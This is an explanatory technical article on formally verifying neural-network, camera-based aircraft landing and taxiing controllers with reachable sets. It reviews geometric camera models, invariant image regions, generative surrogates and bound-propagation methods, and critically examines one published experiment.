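# Formal reachability verification of learned vision-based aircraft landing controllers

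## Landing by camera and what a reachable set shows

A vision-based landing system estimates an aircraft's position from camera images and steers it to a runway or landing pad. In a learned system, a neural network trained on example images processes the camera images. Reachability verification checks such a system by calculation. It starts from a range of situations, such as every position and heading from which an approach might begin, and computes a set containing every situation the aircraft could reach from there. If that set stays clear of obstacles and ends on the landing area, so does every flight that begins in the range, including untested ones.

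Test flights cannot give that assurance on their own, because each one covers only one starting point and one sequence of images. The calculation is demanding, though, because it needs a mathematical description of every step between one movement of the aircraft and the next, including how the camera produces its image of the airport.

### The closed loop

An aircraft's state at any moment is the set of numbers its next movement depends on, such as position, height, pitch and speed. Its pose is its position and orientation relative to the runway or pad. The camera takes an image from the current pose, a perception network turns the image into information the rest of the system can use, a planner picks a path, and a controller converts the path into commands that move the aircraft. The camera then takes another image from the new pose, and this cycle, called the closed loop, repeats until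 touchdown. In *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Bansal, Wang and colleagues built such a loop in simulation for a small aircraft that lands vertically, and they point out that a failure in any one component can compromise the safety of the whole system.

The feedback loop makes errors hard to judge individually. A bad estimate causes a bad correction, which changes where the aircraft is when the camera takes the next image. The network's estimate from that image may be better or worse as a result.

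In many designs, the network outputs a pose, or something from which the pose can be computed geometrically, and a conventional controller does the steering. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) describe such a pipeline in *LARD 2.0*, alongside their public collection of runway images. A detector draws a box around the runway, the software crops the image to that box, and a second stage finds the runway's four corners and some of its outlines. The last stage computes the pose from those points and need not involve learning, because the corners' surveyed positions on the ground and their positions in the image together determine where the camera must be.

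The alternative is a network that takes an image and directly outputs a control action, such as a bank angle or descent rate, which changes how it can be verified. Each image has one correct pose, so an engineer can measure a pose estimate's error in metres and degrees and bound it separately from the steering. But several different bank commands may all lead to a good landing, so the only way to judge a network that outputs them is to follow the resulting flight.

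Bougacha and colleagues also declare the conditions in which the runway detector should work, called its operational design domain. It covers approaches in good weather from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold, within 3° of the centreline on either side, with the nose between 15° down and 5° up. The 3° limit allows the aircraft to be about 314 m to either side of the centreline at the far end and 15 m at the near end. A verifier can take its starting states directly from a declaration like this.

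### What flies in 2026

Aircraft can already land themselves in an emergency, but the best-known certified system, Garmin's Autoland, does not do it by camera. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified Autoland in May 2020, on the Piper M600 (Garmin, 2020). By October 2026, Garmin counted more than 2,500 equipped aircraft across more than 15 models, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. A passenger can activate the system with a button, or it can activate itself when the pilot stops responding. It then compares airports by runway length, distance, terrain, weather and remaining fuel (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*), and flies the approach and landing.

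Garmin's Autoland navigates by GPS, and Garmin requires a GPS approach with both lateral and vertical guidance to the runway. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* adds that an aircraft that loses the GPS signal flies straight on, without attempting to land, until coverage returns. GPS measures height less accurately than horizontal position, so an aircraft without a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground by radio, might level off for touchdown while still ten feet up. Avionics News (2021) carried this argument for adding one. Neither Garmin's announcement nor the FAA's notice mentions a camera. The FAA also warns that the system has no information about people or equipment on the runway.

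Garmin Autoland has a short record in real emergencies. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts one recorded activation. This seems to be the flight described in AVweb's *HondaJet Elite II Certified With Emergency Autoland*. In December 2025, a King Air B200 suddenly lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and the crew, who were still conscious, let the system land the aircraft. The FAA had certified Autoland more than five years earlier, so certification could not have relied on a record of real emergency landings.

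Airbus (2026) describes its Vision Landing Application as "still in the research phase and far from commercial certification". The software analyses runway features in images from onboard cameras. Airbus wants to use it as an additional, independent source of position, which could bring automatic landing to airports without expensive ground equipment. The work goes back to the ATTOL project, which began in 2018. FlightGlobal reported that ATTOL ended after more than 500 flights and that Airbus claimed fully automatic vision-based taxiing, take-off and landing of a commercial aircraft. *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that a later demonstrator, Optimate, logged 500 hours of ground operations before it finished in 2026.

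A camera has guided an airliner to the ground, but it is much harder to determine how often it would fail to do so, and in what conditions. Demonstrations are a slow way to find out, since even 500 faultless camera landings in a row would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly one in 170.

### Reachable sets and the two landing conditions

Write X₀ for the set of starting states, and Reach(X₀, t) for the set of all states the closed loop can be in at time t after starting anywhere in X₀. This is the reachable set. Let G be the landing region and U the unsafe set, which holds for instance every state in which the aircraft touches an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues define a safe landing at time T by two conditions:

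Reach(X₀, T) ⊆ G

Reach(X₀, t) ∩ U = ∅, for every t from 0 to T

At the final time, every possible state lies inside the landing region, and no possible state lies in the unsafe set at any earlier time. Neither condition implies the other, since an aircraft that circles forever in empty sky avoids every obstacle but never lands, and a simulated aircraft can pass straight through a crane and still reach the pad.

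A reachtube is the sequence of reachable sets over a period of time. It resembles a tube around all the possible flight paths, wide at the start and, if the controller is good, narrow at the runway.

No general method can compute the tube exactly for realistic aircraft dynamics. Verification tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set meant to contain the true reachable set, usually along with some states that no flight can reach. If this larger set fits inside the landing region or misses the unsafe set, so does the true reachable set. But if the larger set overlaps the unsafe set, that doesn't prove the aircraft can crash, because the overlap may consist entirely of unreachable states, making the result a false alarm.

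A method is sound if the model it analysed is safe whenever it reports "safe". It is complete if it proves every safe system safe, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "cannot tell" is sound. A method can be both sound and complete for some questions about a single network built from simple units, though its running time can grow very quickly with the size of the network. For closed loops with general nonlinear dynamics and an unbounded time horizon, the problem is undecidable, so a sound method will raise some false alarms.

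Simulated flights have the opposite weakness, because they can miss crashes. The simulated aircraft can reach every state in them, so any crash they contain is a real crash of the model. But even if none of them crash, the flights in between that were not simulated still could.

### A worked example

Take a single number, the lateral offset y: the distance in metres between the aircraft and the runway centreline, positive to one side and negative to the other. Suppose that y starts no more than 20 m to either side, that the network's estimate of y is wrong by at most 3 m, and that at each step the controller removes 10% of the offset it measures. With e for the error in the estimate,

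y(k+1) = y(k) − 0.1 × (y(k) + e(k)) = 0.9 y(k) − 0.1 e(k)

The error term can add at most 0.3 m per step, so the largest possible offset after k steps, r(k), obeys

r(k+1) = 0.9 r(k) + 0.3, with r(0) = 20

The solution is r(k) = 3 + 17 × 0.9ᵏ. The bound is about 5.1 m after 20 steps and tends to 3 m. It cannot go lower, because an aircraft 3 m to one side whose estimate is off by 3 m in the other direction has a measured offset of zero and gets no correction.

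A runway 40 m wide extends 20 m to either side of the centreline. If the aircraft touches down at step 20, its middle is at least 14.9 m inside the edge, and a wheel 5 m out from the middle is at least 9.9 m inside. The aircraft therefore touches down within the landing region. If the unsafe region begins 30 m from the centreline, the aircraft never enters it, because the bound on its distance from the centreline starts at 20 m and only shrinks.

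In this example the computed set contains no extra states, because an error of 3 m in the wrong direction at every step produces the offset r(k). False alarms can arise when a program treats the offset and the correction as two separate ranges. At the first step the offset lies between −20 and 20 m. The measured offset lies between −23 and 23 m, so the correction lies between −2.3 and 2.3 m. Subtracting the correction range from the offset range gives −22.3 to 22.3 m, and the bound keeps growing at every step.

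| Step | Bound with offset and correction linked | Bound with the two treated separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 m | 20.0 m |
| 1 | 18.3 m | 22.3 m |
| 5 | 13.0 m | 34.0 m |
| 10 | 8.9 m | 56.7 m |
| 20 | 5.1 m | 151.7 m |

The right-hand column is sound, since every possible flight lies within 152 m of the centreline. But it is useless because it includes flights that the 3 m limit on the error rules out, in which the aircraft is far to the left and the controller steers it further left by the full amount. Combining the two y terms into the single term 0.9y removes the alarm.

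Soundness also covers only what is in the model, and this model has no wind, so the long-run bound of 3 m is proved only for still air. Adding a crosswind that pushes the aircraft up to half a metre sideways per step raises the bound to 8 m.

### A proof about the network and a proof about the loop

In the example, the 3 m figure describes the estimator, while 5.1 m describes the whole control loop. Proving something about a network means showing that its output stays within some range for every image in some set. A typical result is that the estimated offset shifts by less than a metre if every pixel gets slightly brighter. Such a result doesn't cover how the aircraft moves over time.

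The network's accuracy does not by itself determine whether the aircraft stays on the runway. If the controller overreacts and corrects by 180% of the measured offset at each step, the bound obeys r(k+1) = 0.8 r(k) + 5.4, even though the network and its 3 m error limit are unchanged. The bound reaches 21.4 m after one step, which is off the runway, and climbs towards 27 m. A network can also exceed its 3 m limit now and then without much harm. Under the original controller, one isolated estimate that is wrong by 30 m moves the aircraft by 3 m, and the following steps remove most of that shift.

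The effects of persistent errors accumulate. If the network keeps mistaking a parallel runway 300 m away for the correct one, the first correction is 30 m, and each later one moves the aircraft further towards the wrong runway. This is a realistic concern because, as Bougacha and colleagues note, airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. The first version of their dataset covered only airports with one runway.

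### The missing equation

The whole example depends on the 3 m figure, which nothing so far has justified. Proving it would require knowing every image the camera could produce from every state in the starting range, and showing that the network's estimate is close enough on all of them. Engineers have equations for the aircraft's movement that link forces to the next state, but no equation is given for the image each state produces.

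The image depends on far more than the aircraft's state, including the angle of the sun, wet asphalt, fresh paint and, in a simulated scene, whatever the satellite photograph captured. Bougacha and colleagues render the same poses with five tools, including Google Earth and the flight simulator X-Plane, turning the six numbers of each pose into an image of about a million pixels. The textures differ between tools. Before correction, the apparent positions of the runway corners also differ, often by a few metres.

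Without that equation, a verification program is limited to the right-hand column of the table. It may have a range for the offset and a range for the network's output, but it cannot determine which outputs go with which offsets, so it cannot collect terms.

Researchers have tried four ways around this. Some model the camera geometrically, reducing the runway to a few lines and corners whose pixel positions can be calculated from the aircraft's pose. Others train a surrogate, a second, simpler network that stands in for the camera during the proof. A third group leaves images out of the loop calculation and bounds the estimator's error as a function of state and environment. This bound is an explicit assumption called a perception contract, and the 3 m bound is the simplest case. A fourth group, including Bansal and colleagues, treats the simulator as a black box and computes the reachtube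 from sampled flights, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

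## Writing the camera as equations and verifying the whole loop

An exact equation for the image exists if the scene is simple enough. If the airport consists only of the two side edges of one runway, and each pixel is either 0 or 1, geometry determines every pixel from the aircraft's pose. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) expressed this geometry as a neural network with hand-chosen weights and attached it to the network that steers the aircraft, so that existing verification programs could analyse both together.

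Engineers built most of those programs to check whether a network's output stays within limits when every pixel changes by a small amount. A moving camera changes images differently. *Verification of Visual Controllers* (2025) gives the example of a slight change in camera angle, which can alter every pixel. In a black-and-white picture, a runway edge that shifts by one pixel turns some pixels from 0 to 1, the largest possible change, so a limit loose enough to allow that change at every pixel would allow every image.

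### From a point on the runway to a pixel

The usual idealisation is the pinhole camera, in which light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through one tiny hole and lands on the sensor behind it. If a point is X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres in front of it, its pixel coordinates are

u = u₀ + F × X / Z

v = v₀ − F × Y / Z

Here u and v are pixel coordinates measured from the left and bottom edges of the image, (u₀, v₀) is the image center, and F is the focal length in pixels.

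In an example with F = 1,000, an aircraft flies level on the centreline, 50 m up and 1,000 m before a runway 40 m wide and 3,000 m long. The near left corner of the runway appears 20 pixels left of the middle of the image and 50 below it. The far left corner, 4,000 m away, appears 5 pixels left and 12.5 below. If the aircraft moves one metre to the right, the near corner shifts by one pixel and the far corner by a quarter of a pixel.

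Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe the aircraft by four numbers: lateral offset x, height y, distance along the runway z, and pitch θ. Roll and heading stay fixed. The calculation first rotates and shifts a point's runway coordinates into camera coordinates X, Y and Z. The last step rounds the image coordinates u and v down to whole pixels. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the model to all six numbers of a pose and to any flat target made of polygons, such as a stop sign or a taxiway marking.

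### The camera as a neural network

Many network checkers work on networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of them can only compute functions made of straight or flat pieces. Dividing by distance is not such a function. Santa Cruz and Shoukry get round this by describing the aircraft's state in terms of where the two ends of a runway edge appear in the image. With the near end of the runway as the origin, and the left edge 20 m to the left of the centreline, the new coordinates are

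ζ₁ = u₀ + F (x − 20) / z

ζ₂ = v₀ − F y / z

ζ₃ = u₀ + F (x − 20) / (z + 3000 cos θ)

ζ₄ = v₀ − F (y + 3000 sin θ) / (z + 3000 cos θ)

ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃

The near end of the edge is at (ζ₁, ζ₂) in the image and the far end is at (ζ₃, ζ₄). The conversion to these coordinates contains all the division, sines and cosines. The network checker no longer has to handle these operations, but they still affect the equations for the aircraft's movement, which now have to use the new coordinates.

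The remaining task is to decide which pixels the line between the two ends passes through. Each pixel is a small square. The line crosses the side of the square from corner A to corner B if two things hold: the ends of the runway line are on opposite sides of the line through A and B, and A and B are on opposite sides of the runway line. The sign of a simple expression shows which side a point is on. For the near end of the runway and the pixel side AB, it is

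O₁ = ζ₁(A_y − B_y) + ζ₂(B_x − A_x) + A_xB_y − A_yB_x

A and B never move, so this is linear in ζ. Finding A's side of the runway line requires the products ζ₁ζ₄ and ζ₂ζ₃, which are not linear, so the fifth coordinate supplies them.

The signs of a and b can be compared by computing |a + b| − |a| − |b|, which is zero when the signs are the same and negative when they are opposite. Since |x| = max{x, 0} + max{−x, 0}, each absolute value takes two ReLU units and each comparison takes six. Repeating the comparisons for all four sides of a pixel and combining the results takes 68 units per pixel for each runway line. The dimensions of the camera and the pixel grid determine all the weights, so no training is needed.

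This network outputs an image, which the controller takes as input, so the two can be joined into one network that takes the aircraft's position, in ζ coordinates, and returns a control action. The image becomes an intermediate layer. A checker can therefore relate each position to the action it leads to, which it couldn't do when it had only one range for the offset and another for the network's output.

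Santa Cruz and Shoukry's camera network cannot produce exactly the same images as the pinhole model, although they state that it does, because a ReLU network's output varies continuously with its input, whereas a pixel in the pinhole model jumps from 0 to 1. The construction needs either a final threshold, which is not a ReLU unit, or a narrow band of positions in which some pixels have values between 0 and 1. The crossing test also misses a runway line so distant that it fits inside one pixel, because such a line crosses none of the pixel's sides. Both gaps look repairable, but until someone repairs them, a proof about the joined network does not quite establish the same result for the pinhole camera.

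### Dividing the approach into cells

Santa Cruz and Shoukry model the aircraft's motion over time with a finite-state abstraction, which groups the infinitely many possible states into a finite number of cells and records which cells the aircraft can reach from each one in one time step. The result is a graph that a program called a model checker can search exhaustively for a path that breaks a requirement.

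To find the moves out of a cell, they first calculate where the aircraft goes from the cell's centre. An aircraft elsewhere in the cell will end up somewhere else, partly because it started from a different place and partly because its camera took a different image, which may have led to a different action. Their bound on the distance δ between the two next states has one term for each cause:

δ ≤ β(ε, τ) + γ(μ, τ)

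Here ε is the cell's radius, τ is the time step, and μ is the largest difference between the action at the centre and the action anywhere else in the cell. The functions β and γ come from the aircraft's equations of motion. The graph should include a move to every cell within δ of the centre's next state. If no path in that graph breaks the requirement, no flight of the model does.

Computing μ exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry found the upper bounds from existing tools too loose to be useful. Instead, they guess a small μ, build the graph, check it, and repeat with larger values until the requirement fails. The largest value that still passes, μ_max, is how much the controller may vary within a cell without putting the requirement at risk. For each cell, a network checker called PeregriNN must then prove that the joined network's action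 stays within μ_max of its value at the centre. Such tools can check this because it involves only a single network with a box of inputs.

The method is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms. One source is the fifth coordinate, ζ₅. A box of ζ values lets ζ₅ vary independently of the four numbers that determine it, so the box includes combinations that no aircraft position produces. The same kind of lost dependence made the bound in the lateral-offset example grow to 152 m.

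### What the experiment covered

The test aircraft flies at a constant 25 m/s with its heading fixed towards the runway. Its state consists of distance, height and pitch, and the neural network controller controls only how fast the pitch changes. The network receives 16 by 16 pixel images and has two layers of 128 neurons. Santa Cruz and Shoukry trained it to imitate a set of example flights.

The grid covers ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃, each from 0 to 16 in one-pixel steps, for a total of 4,096 cells. The time step is 0.1 s, and the model-checking horizon is 20 steps. Building and checking the graph took 2,000 s at μ = 0.1 and 7,000 s at μ = 1.1, the reported μ_max. PeregriNN averaged 76 s per cell. Santa Cruz and Shoukry concluded that the network was safe.

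The requirement behind that verdict has a very small unsafe set, forbidding only the situation in which the aircraft is 800 m away and 200 m up with a pitch of 1 radian (57°). It does not require the aircraft to reach the runway, so it covers only the second of the two landing conditions.

The time limit weakens the requirement further. Twenty steps last 2 s, in which the aircraft flies 50 m. The landing that Santa Cruz and Shoukry plot begins 1,000 m away and 1,000 m up, about 825 m from the forbidden position, and lasts 1,000 steps. From there, no controller could bring the aircraft to the forbidden position within 2 s. Santa Cruz and Shoukry do not give the starting set used in the experiment, so the check may have proved nothing about the network.

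μ_max also suggests that the requirement constrained the controller only loosely. An action is a pitch rate, and 1.1 radians per second is 63° per second. The controller could still pass if it raised the nose at 30° per second in one corner of a cell and lowered it at 30° per second in the middle.

It is also unclear whether the forbidden state is on the grid. The paper gives a focal length of 400 mm but no sensor size. The formula for ζ₂ puts the near end of the runway at 8 − 1.6/H in that state, where H is the height of the sensor in metres. This is within the grid's range of 0 to 16 only if the sensor is at least 20 cm tall, several times larger than in ordinary cameras.

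The divergence bound raises a more general problem. For cells of radius 1 and μ = 1.1, the published formulas give

β = √8 × √(1² + 1² + 1²) × e^0.1 ≈ 5.4

γ = √(25 × (e^0.2 − 1)) × 1.1 ≈ 2.6

and so δ is about 8.0 cells, on an axis that has only 16. From the middle of the grid, an uncertainty of 8 cells in each direction covers everything. A more generous reading takes the radius as 0.5, since 4,096 cells one pixel wide have that half-width, and gives about 5.3. That still reaches 11 of the 16 cells along each axis, or roughly a third of the whole grid. At long range the aircraft's own movement hardly changes the image in 0.1 s, so three or four steps would be enough to connect any cell to any other.

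With a graph like that, the model checker should find a path to any unsafe cell on the grid well within 20 steps and reject the system, but Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the system passed. Either their software computed the moves differently from the published formulas, or the forbidden state was off the grid. Units may partly explain this, because Santa Cruz and Shoukry derive β from distances between aircraft states, in metres and radians, then apply it to cells measured in pixels without showing the conversion. The bound is also looser than it needs to be. Two aircraft that are 1 m apart, with the same pitch and the same command, stay 1 m apart, but β allows them to be 3.1 m apart after one step.

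The number of cells PeregriNN checked is also uncertain. The published timings cover 100 random cells and cells 1 to 500, at most 600 of the 4,096, or under 15%. Checking all 4,096 at 76 s each would have taken about three and a half days, which is feasible, but Santa Cruz and Shoukry do not say they did it. The proof needs a result for every cell the aircraft might enter, and because the bound is so loose, that includes nearly all of them.

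The published pseudocode can return "safe" even when a cell has failed. It checks the cells in a loop and overwrites the overall verdict each time, so the final verdict is that of the last cell. The loop that searches for μ_max stops only after a value has failed, and then returns that value or a larger one instead of the last one that succeeded. The argument for soundness applies to the method described in the text, but the algorithm as printed is not sound. Each fault takes a line or two to fix, and the actual software may have neither.

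The experiment is therefore good evidence that someone can build the joined network and run a checker on it, but very weak evidence that the controller lands safely.

### The cost of more pixels

The camera network grows with the number of pixels. It needs 17,408 units per runway line at 16 by 16 pixels and about 20.9 million at 640 by 480, compared with 256 neurons in the controller. If the cells stay one pixel wide, their number grows even faster, roughly with the cube of the image's width. The last column below assumes that each check still takes 76 s, which is optimistic because the network would be far larger.

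| Image size | ReLU units per runway line | Cells one pixel wide | Time to check every cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 17,408 | 4,096 | 3.6 days |
| 128 × 96 | 835,584 | 1.6 million | 3.8 years |
| 640 × 480 | 20.9 million | 197 million | 473 years |

Wider cells would reduce the count, but each would contain more distinct images, and the controller's action would vary more within it. Many computers could also share the work, since the cells are independent.

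Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge the scaling problem and add that their camera model has no noise and that they leave robustness to wind for future work. The modeled scene is also very bare. A real photograph contains taxiways, roads, buildings and shadows, so other software would have to reduce it to two clean lines before the proof could apply. Their *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2023) addresses part of this problem by using the same camera network to filter out other objects and certify a position estimate.

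### Regions where the image stays the same

The proof can also avoid analysing the network. A digital image changes in steps, so a camera that moves very slightly usually produces exactly the same picture. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, 2023) defines an invariant region as a set of camera positions that all produce the same image. The controller gets the same input throughout the region and therefore outputs the same action, which can be found by running the network once, whatever its size or design.

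Their scenes consist of coloured triangles, as in computer graphics, and their rendering procedure depends only on which pixel each corner of each triangle falls in. If a corner has horizontal position x₀ and is d metres in front of the camera, it stays in pixel column a for every camera position x that satisfies

a ≤ F (x₀ − x) / d < a + 1

This range is d/F metres wide. Habeeb and colleagues model a small drone with a 49 by 49 pixel camera. When a corner is 10 m away, the camera can move within a rectangle of about 15 by 11 cm without the corner changing pixel. Each corner has its own rectangle, and the invariant region is where all the rectangles overlap. The rectangles shrink as the camera approaches, so the region is shaped like a pyramid with its top cut off.

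The algorithm divides the starting set into invariant regions, runs the network once for each, and moves each region by the resulting action for one time step of about 33 ms. It checks whether the space each region sweeps through touches any triangle. Then it divides the moved regions into invariant regions again and repeats until every region has reached the target or one has collided.

In this model the drone flies at a constant velocity during each step, so a region moves without changing shape and the computed set contains only reachable states. The method is therefore complete as well as sound. The general undecidability result does not apply because Habeeb and colleagues assume that the drone advances by at least a minimum amount in every step, which limits the number of steps. They also assume that the drone is a single point, nothing else in the scene moves, and the camera always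 faces the same way.

The network in the experiments chooses between left, straight and right to follow a road lined with obstacles. Most starting sets are cubes 1 cm across, and the target is about 10 m ahead. Of 18 runs with the basic algorithm, two proved safety, seven found a collision, and nine reached the 30-minute time limit, including one in a scene with only 66 edges.

A second version groups regions that lead to the same action and moves a single shape containing all of them. This adds unreachable states, so when the shape hits something, the algorithm traces the collision back to the start to check whether it is real. This version reached a verdict in all 18 runs, although in the largest scene, with 786 edges, Habeeb and colleagues had to shrink one starting cube to a quarter of its volume to prove safety.

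In their 2023 paper, Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that invariant regions can handle only simple scenes made of triangles. The number of corners is a bigger obstacle than the restriction to triangles, which can approximate almost any surface. If 700 corners, all 10 m away, are spread evenly over the pixels, their boundaries cut one face of a 1 cm cube into roughly 3,000 pieces, and most of those pieces split again at the next step.

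Even a bare runway would produce many regions at a useful resolution. Suppose a camera with the same lens but 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is 1 km from a runway with four corners, somewhere in a window 40 m wide and 40 m high. The near corners shift to a new pixel every time the camera moves 37 cm sideways or 49 cm vertically. These shifts and those of the far corners, 3 km further on, divide the window into about 27,000 regions for a single distance and camera angle. A landing aircraft also changes its pitch. Habeeb and colleagues explain how to add orientation to the state, but their experiments do not include it.

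A later tool, described in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024), replaces exact images with interval images. An interval image gives each pixel a range of colours that covers every picture the camera could take from a region. A network checker then finds every action that an image within those ranges could cause. If these actions could lead to a collision, the tool divides the region into smaller pieces, using invariant regions if necessary, until it has shown whether the collision can really happen.

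The new tool was much faster. In a scene of buildings with 5,187 edges, the older tool took more than nine hours to find 22 invariant regions, which still did not cover the 1 cm starting cube. The new tool computed an interval image for the cube in three minutes and proved the 6.5 m flight safe in under 50 minutes. It also completed eleven large scenes on which the older tool never finished. One of these, a model of city streets with 95,850 edges, took 76 hours for a 10.5 m flight.

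Long distances are still a problem. When Habeeb and colleagues moved the target to 25.5 m in five of these scenes, the tool ran for 20 hours on each without proving safety or finding a collision. The landing approach in Bougacha and colleagues' operational design domain is more than 5,700 m long.

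## Replacing the camera with a learned or approximate image model

A learned surrogate needs only example images, whereas the geometric methods need a complete description of the scene and take more computation with each edge in it. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network to generate the image a camera would take from a given state. They joined this network to the controller, as Santa Cruz and Shoukry later did with their hand-built camera network, and computed reachable sets for the pair.

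The aircraft in their study only taxis along a runway. Follow-up studies have used the same taxiing problem, a braking car, or exercises such as balancing a pole on a cart. These studies offer methods for landing but no landing results.

### A generator joined to the controller

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B moving at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. Its state consists of the lateral offset p from the centreline and the heading error θ. Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane, all from one 200 m stretch of runway, and shrank them to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The controller network estimates p and θ from an image of this size, and a fixed formula sets the steering angle to φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

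The image generator came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained against a discriminator that learns to distinguish generated images from the training images. This generator receives the state plus two extra numbers, called the latent vector, which let it produce more than one image for the same state. The extra numbers are necessary because the state doesn't include how far along the runway the aircraft is, so one image may show a dash of the painted centreline where another shows the gap between two dashes.

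The joined network has four inputs, two for the state and two for the latent vector, whereas the controller alone has 128. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree. For each cell, a network checker bounds the steering angle over every state in the cell and every allowed latent vector. The equations of motion then give the range of possible next states:

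p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed, Δt is the time step and L is the 5 m distance between the front and back wheels. Every cell that overlaps the range counts as reachable.

The reachable set from all offsets up to 10 m and heading errors up to 10° shrank within 16 seconds to a small region around the centreline and stayed there. A separate calculation proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting cells. It was inconclusive for cells near the edge with the nose pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn back.

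Both proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. To estimate what the generator leaves out, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the closest image it can produce for the same state. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black. This check exposed a flaw in one candidate generator, which had learned to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes. A proof based on that generator would not have covered any image with a dash in it.

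The generator that Katz and colleagues kept matched its training images much more closely, but distances measured on those images don't show how well it would match new ones. A small distance between two images also doesn't guarantee similar steering commands. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work on this taxiing problem in which a search found sequences of image noise that made the controller steer the aircraft off the runway.

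The proof therefore does not extend to X-Plane's own images, and a real camera is a further step away.

### Why the latent range inflates the result

Latent variables have no units. During training, each one takes random values between −1 and 1, and the generator learns to associate those values with whatever differences exist among the training images. The verifier must then consider a box of latent values, and it is hard to say how large that box should be. A box that is too wide adds images no camera would take, while one that is too narrow may leave out realistic images.

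Katz and colleagues found in their first verification results that the generator often produced distorted images near the edge of the latent range, so they narrowed the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removed 36% of the latent square. They report that the change hardly affected the match with the training images, but it also made the property easier to prove.

The latent vector also allows sequences of images that cannot occur. A taxiing aircraft passes the dashes in a fixed order, but in the proof the latent vector can change freely at every step, so the markings can appear and vanish in any order, including the one that causes the worst control errors. Adding the distance along the runway to the state would remove much of this freedom, but it would also add a third dimension of cells.

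### Passing a set through the layers

To bound the steering angle for a cell, the checker must pass a set of inputs through every layer of the joined network. Weighted sums are fairly easy to handle because they turn flat-sided sets into other flat-sided sets. The difficulty comes from nonlinear units such as the ReLU.

Suppose a crude controller corrects only when the aircraft is to the right of the centreline. A single ReLU unit receives the offset y, which lies between −20 and 20 m, and the controller subtracts 10% of the unit's output from the offset. An aircraft on the left stays where it is and one on the right moves 10% closer to the centreline, so the next offset lies between −20 and 18 m.

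Interval arithmetic keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. The unit's output lies between 0 and 20 and the correction between 0 and 2 m, so the next offset lies between −22 and 20 m. These bounds do not capture the fact that the largest correction occurs only on the far right.

Linear bounds preserve some of that connection by enclosing the unit's output between two straight lines in y. The output is at least y and at most (y + 20)/2, so the next offset is between 0.95y − 1 and 0.9y. Over the whole range of y, these bounds give the exact range of next offsets, −20 to 18 m. The choice of lines matters, because zero is also a valid lower line but would raise the upper limit on the next offset to 20 m. The bounds are also loose inside the range. At y = 0 they allow a correction of up to 1 m when the actual correction is zero, and later layers can amplify this looseness.

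A star set describes a region as a centre plus a combination of directions, with linear constraints on how far each direction may extend. An exact analysis splits the set wherever a unit's output changes slope. Here it produces one piece for the left side and one for the right, and each piece keeps its exact relation to the original offset. But the number of pieces can double at every such unit, so large networks need an approximate version that avoids some splits by adding slack.

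*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on a car that brakes behind a stopped vehicle and on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. Each run followed a small box of starting states for 20 steps. The table gives the average width of the computed range for the safety margin, so smaller is better.

| Method | Braking: width | Braking: time per box | CartPole: width | CartPole: time per box |
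|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.960 | 0.13 s | 0.695 | 0.07 s |
| Linear bounds, faster variant | 0.624 | 1.85 s | 0.013 | 0.81 s |
| Linear bounds, tighter variant | 0.231 | 98 s | 0.010 | 53 s |
| Approximate star sets | 0.205 | 149 s | 0.010 | 894 s |

The interval method is fast, but its bounds are too loose for the speed to help. Geng and colleagues ran it on more than 130,000 cells across CartPole's full starting set and certified none of them.

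### Composition and unrolling

Tighter network bounds solve only part of the problem, because the result also has to pass from one time step to the next. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (2025), Cai, Fan and Bak found that the earlier taxiing method loses precision both within a step and between steps.

The method treats the range of steering angles and the range of states as independent within a step, which also loosened the bound in the lateral-offset example. Cai and colleagues call the resulting looseness one-step error.

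Between steps, the method rounds the reachable set outwards to whole cells. If the set covers only part of a cell, the next step starts from the entire cell. This multi-step error accumulates even when the bounds within each step are exact.

To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues compose the equations of motion with the generator and controller, so that the checker bounds the next state directly. They first added the equations as another network layer, but this failed because the checker's initial bounds on the steering angle went past 90°, the angle at which the tangent is infinite. They then switched to exact star sets for the network and replaced the nonlinear equations of motion with local linear approximations, plus a margin for the approximation error.

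One way to reduce multi-step error is to unroll the loop. Two copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion are joined end to end into one network that maps the current state to the state two steps later. The reachable set then needs rounding only after the second step. The checker must still examine the first step separately, or it could miss a collision at that step. Each copy has its own latent vector, so unrolling more steps adds inputs as well as layers.

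| Method | Cells reached from one cell after two steps | Cells in the converged set |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' method | 55 | 661 |
| Composition | 40 | 383 |
| Composition and two-step unrolling | 25 | 240 |

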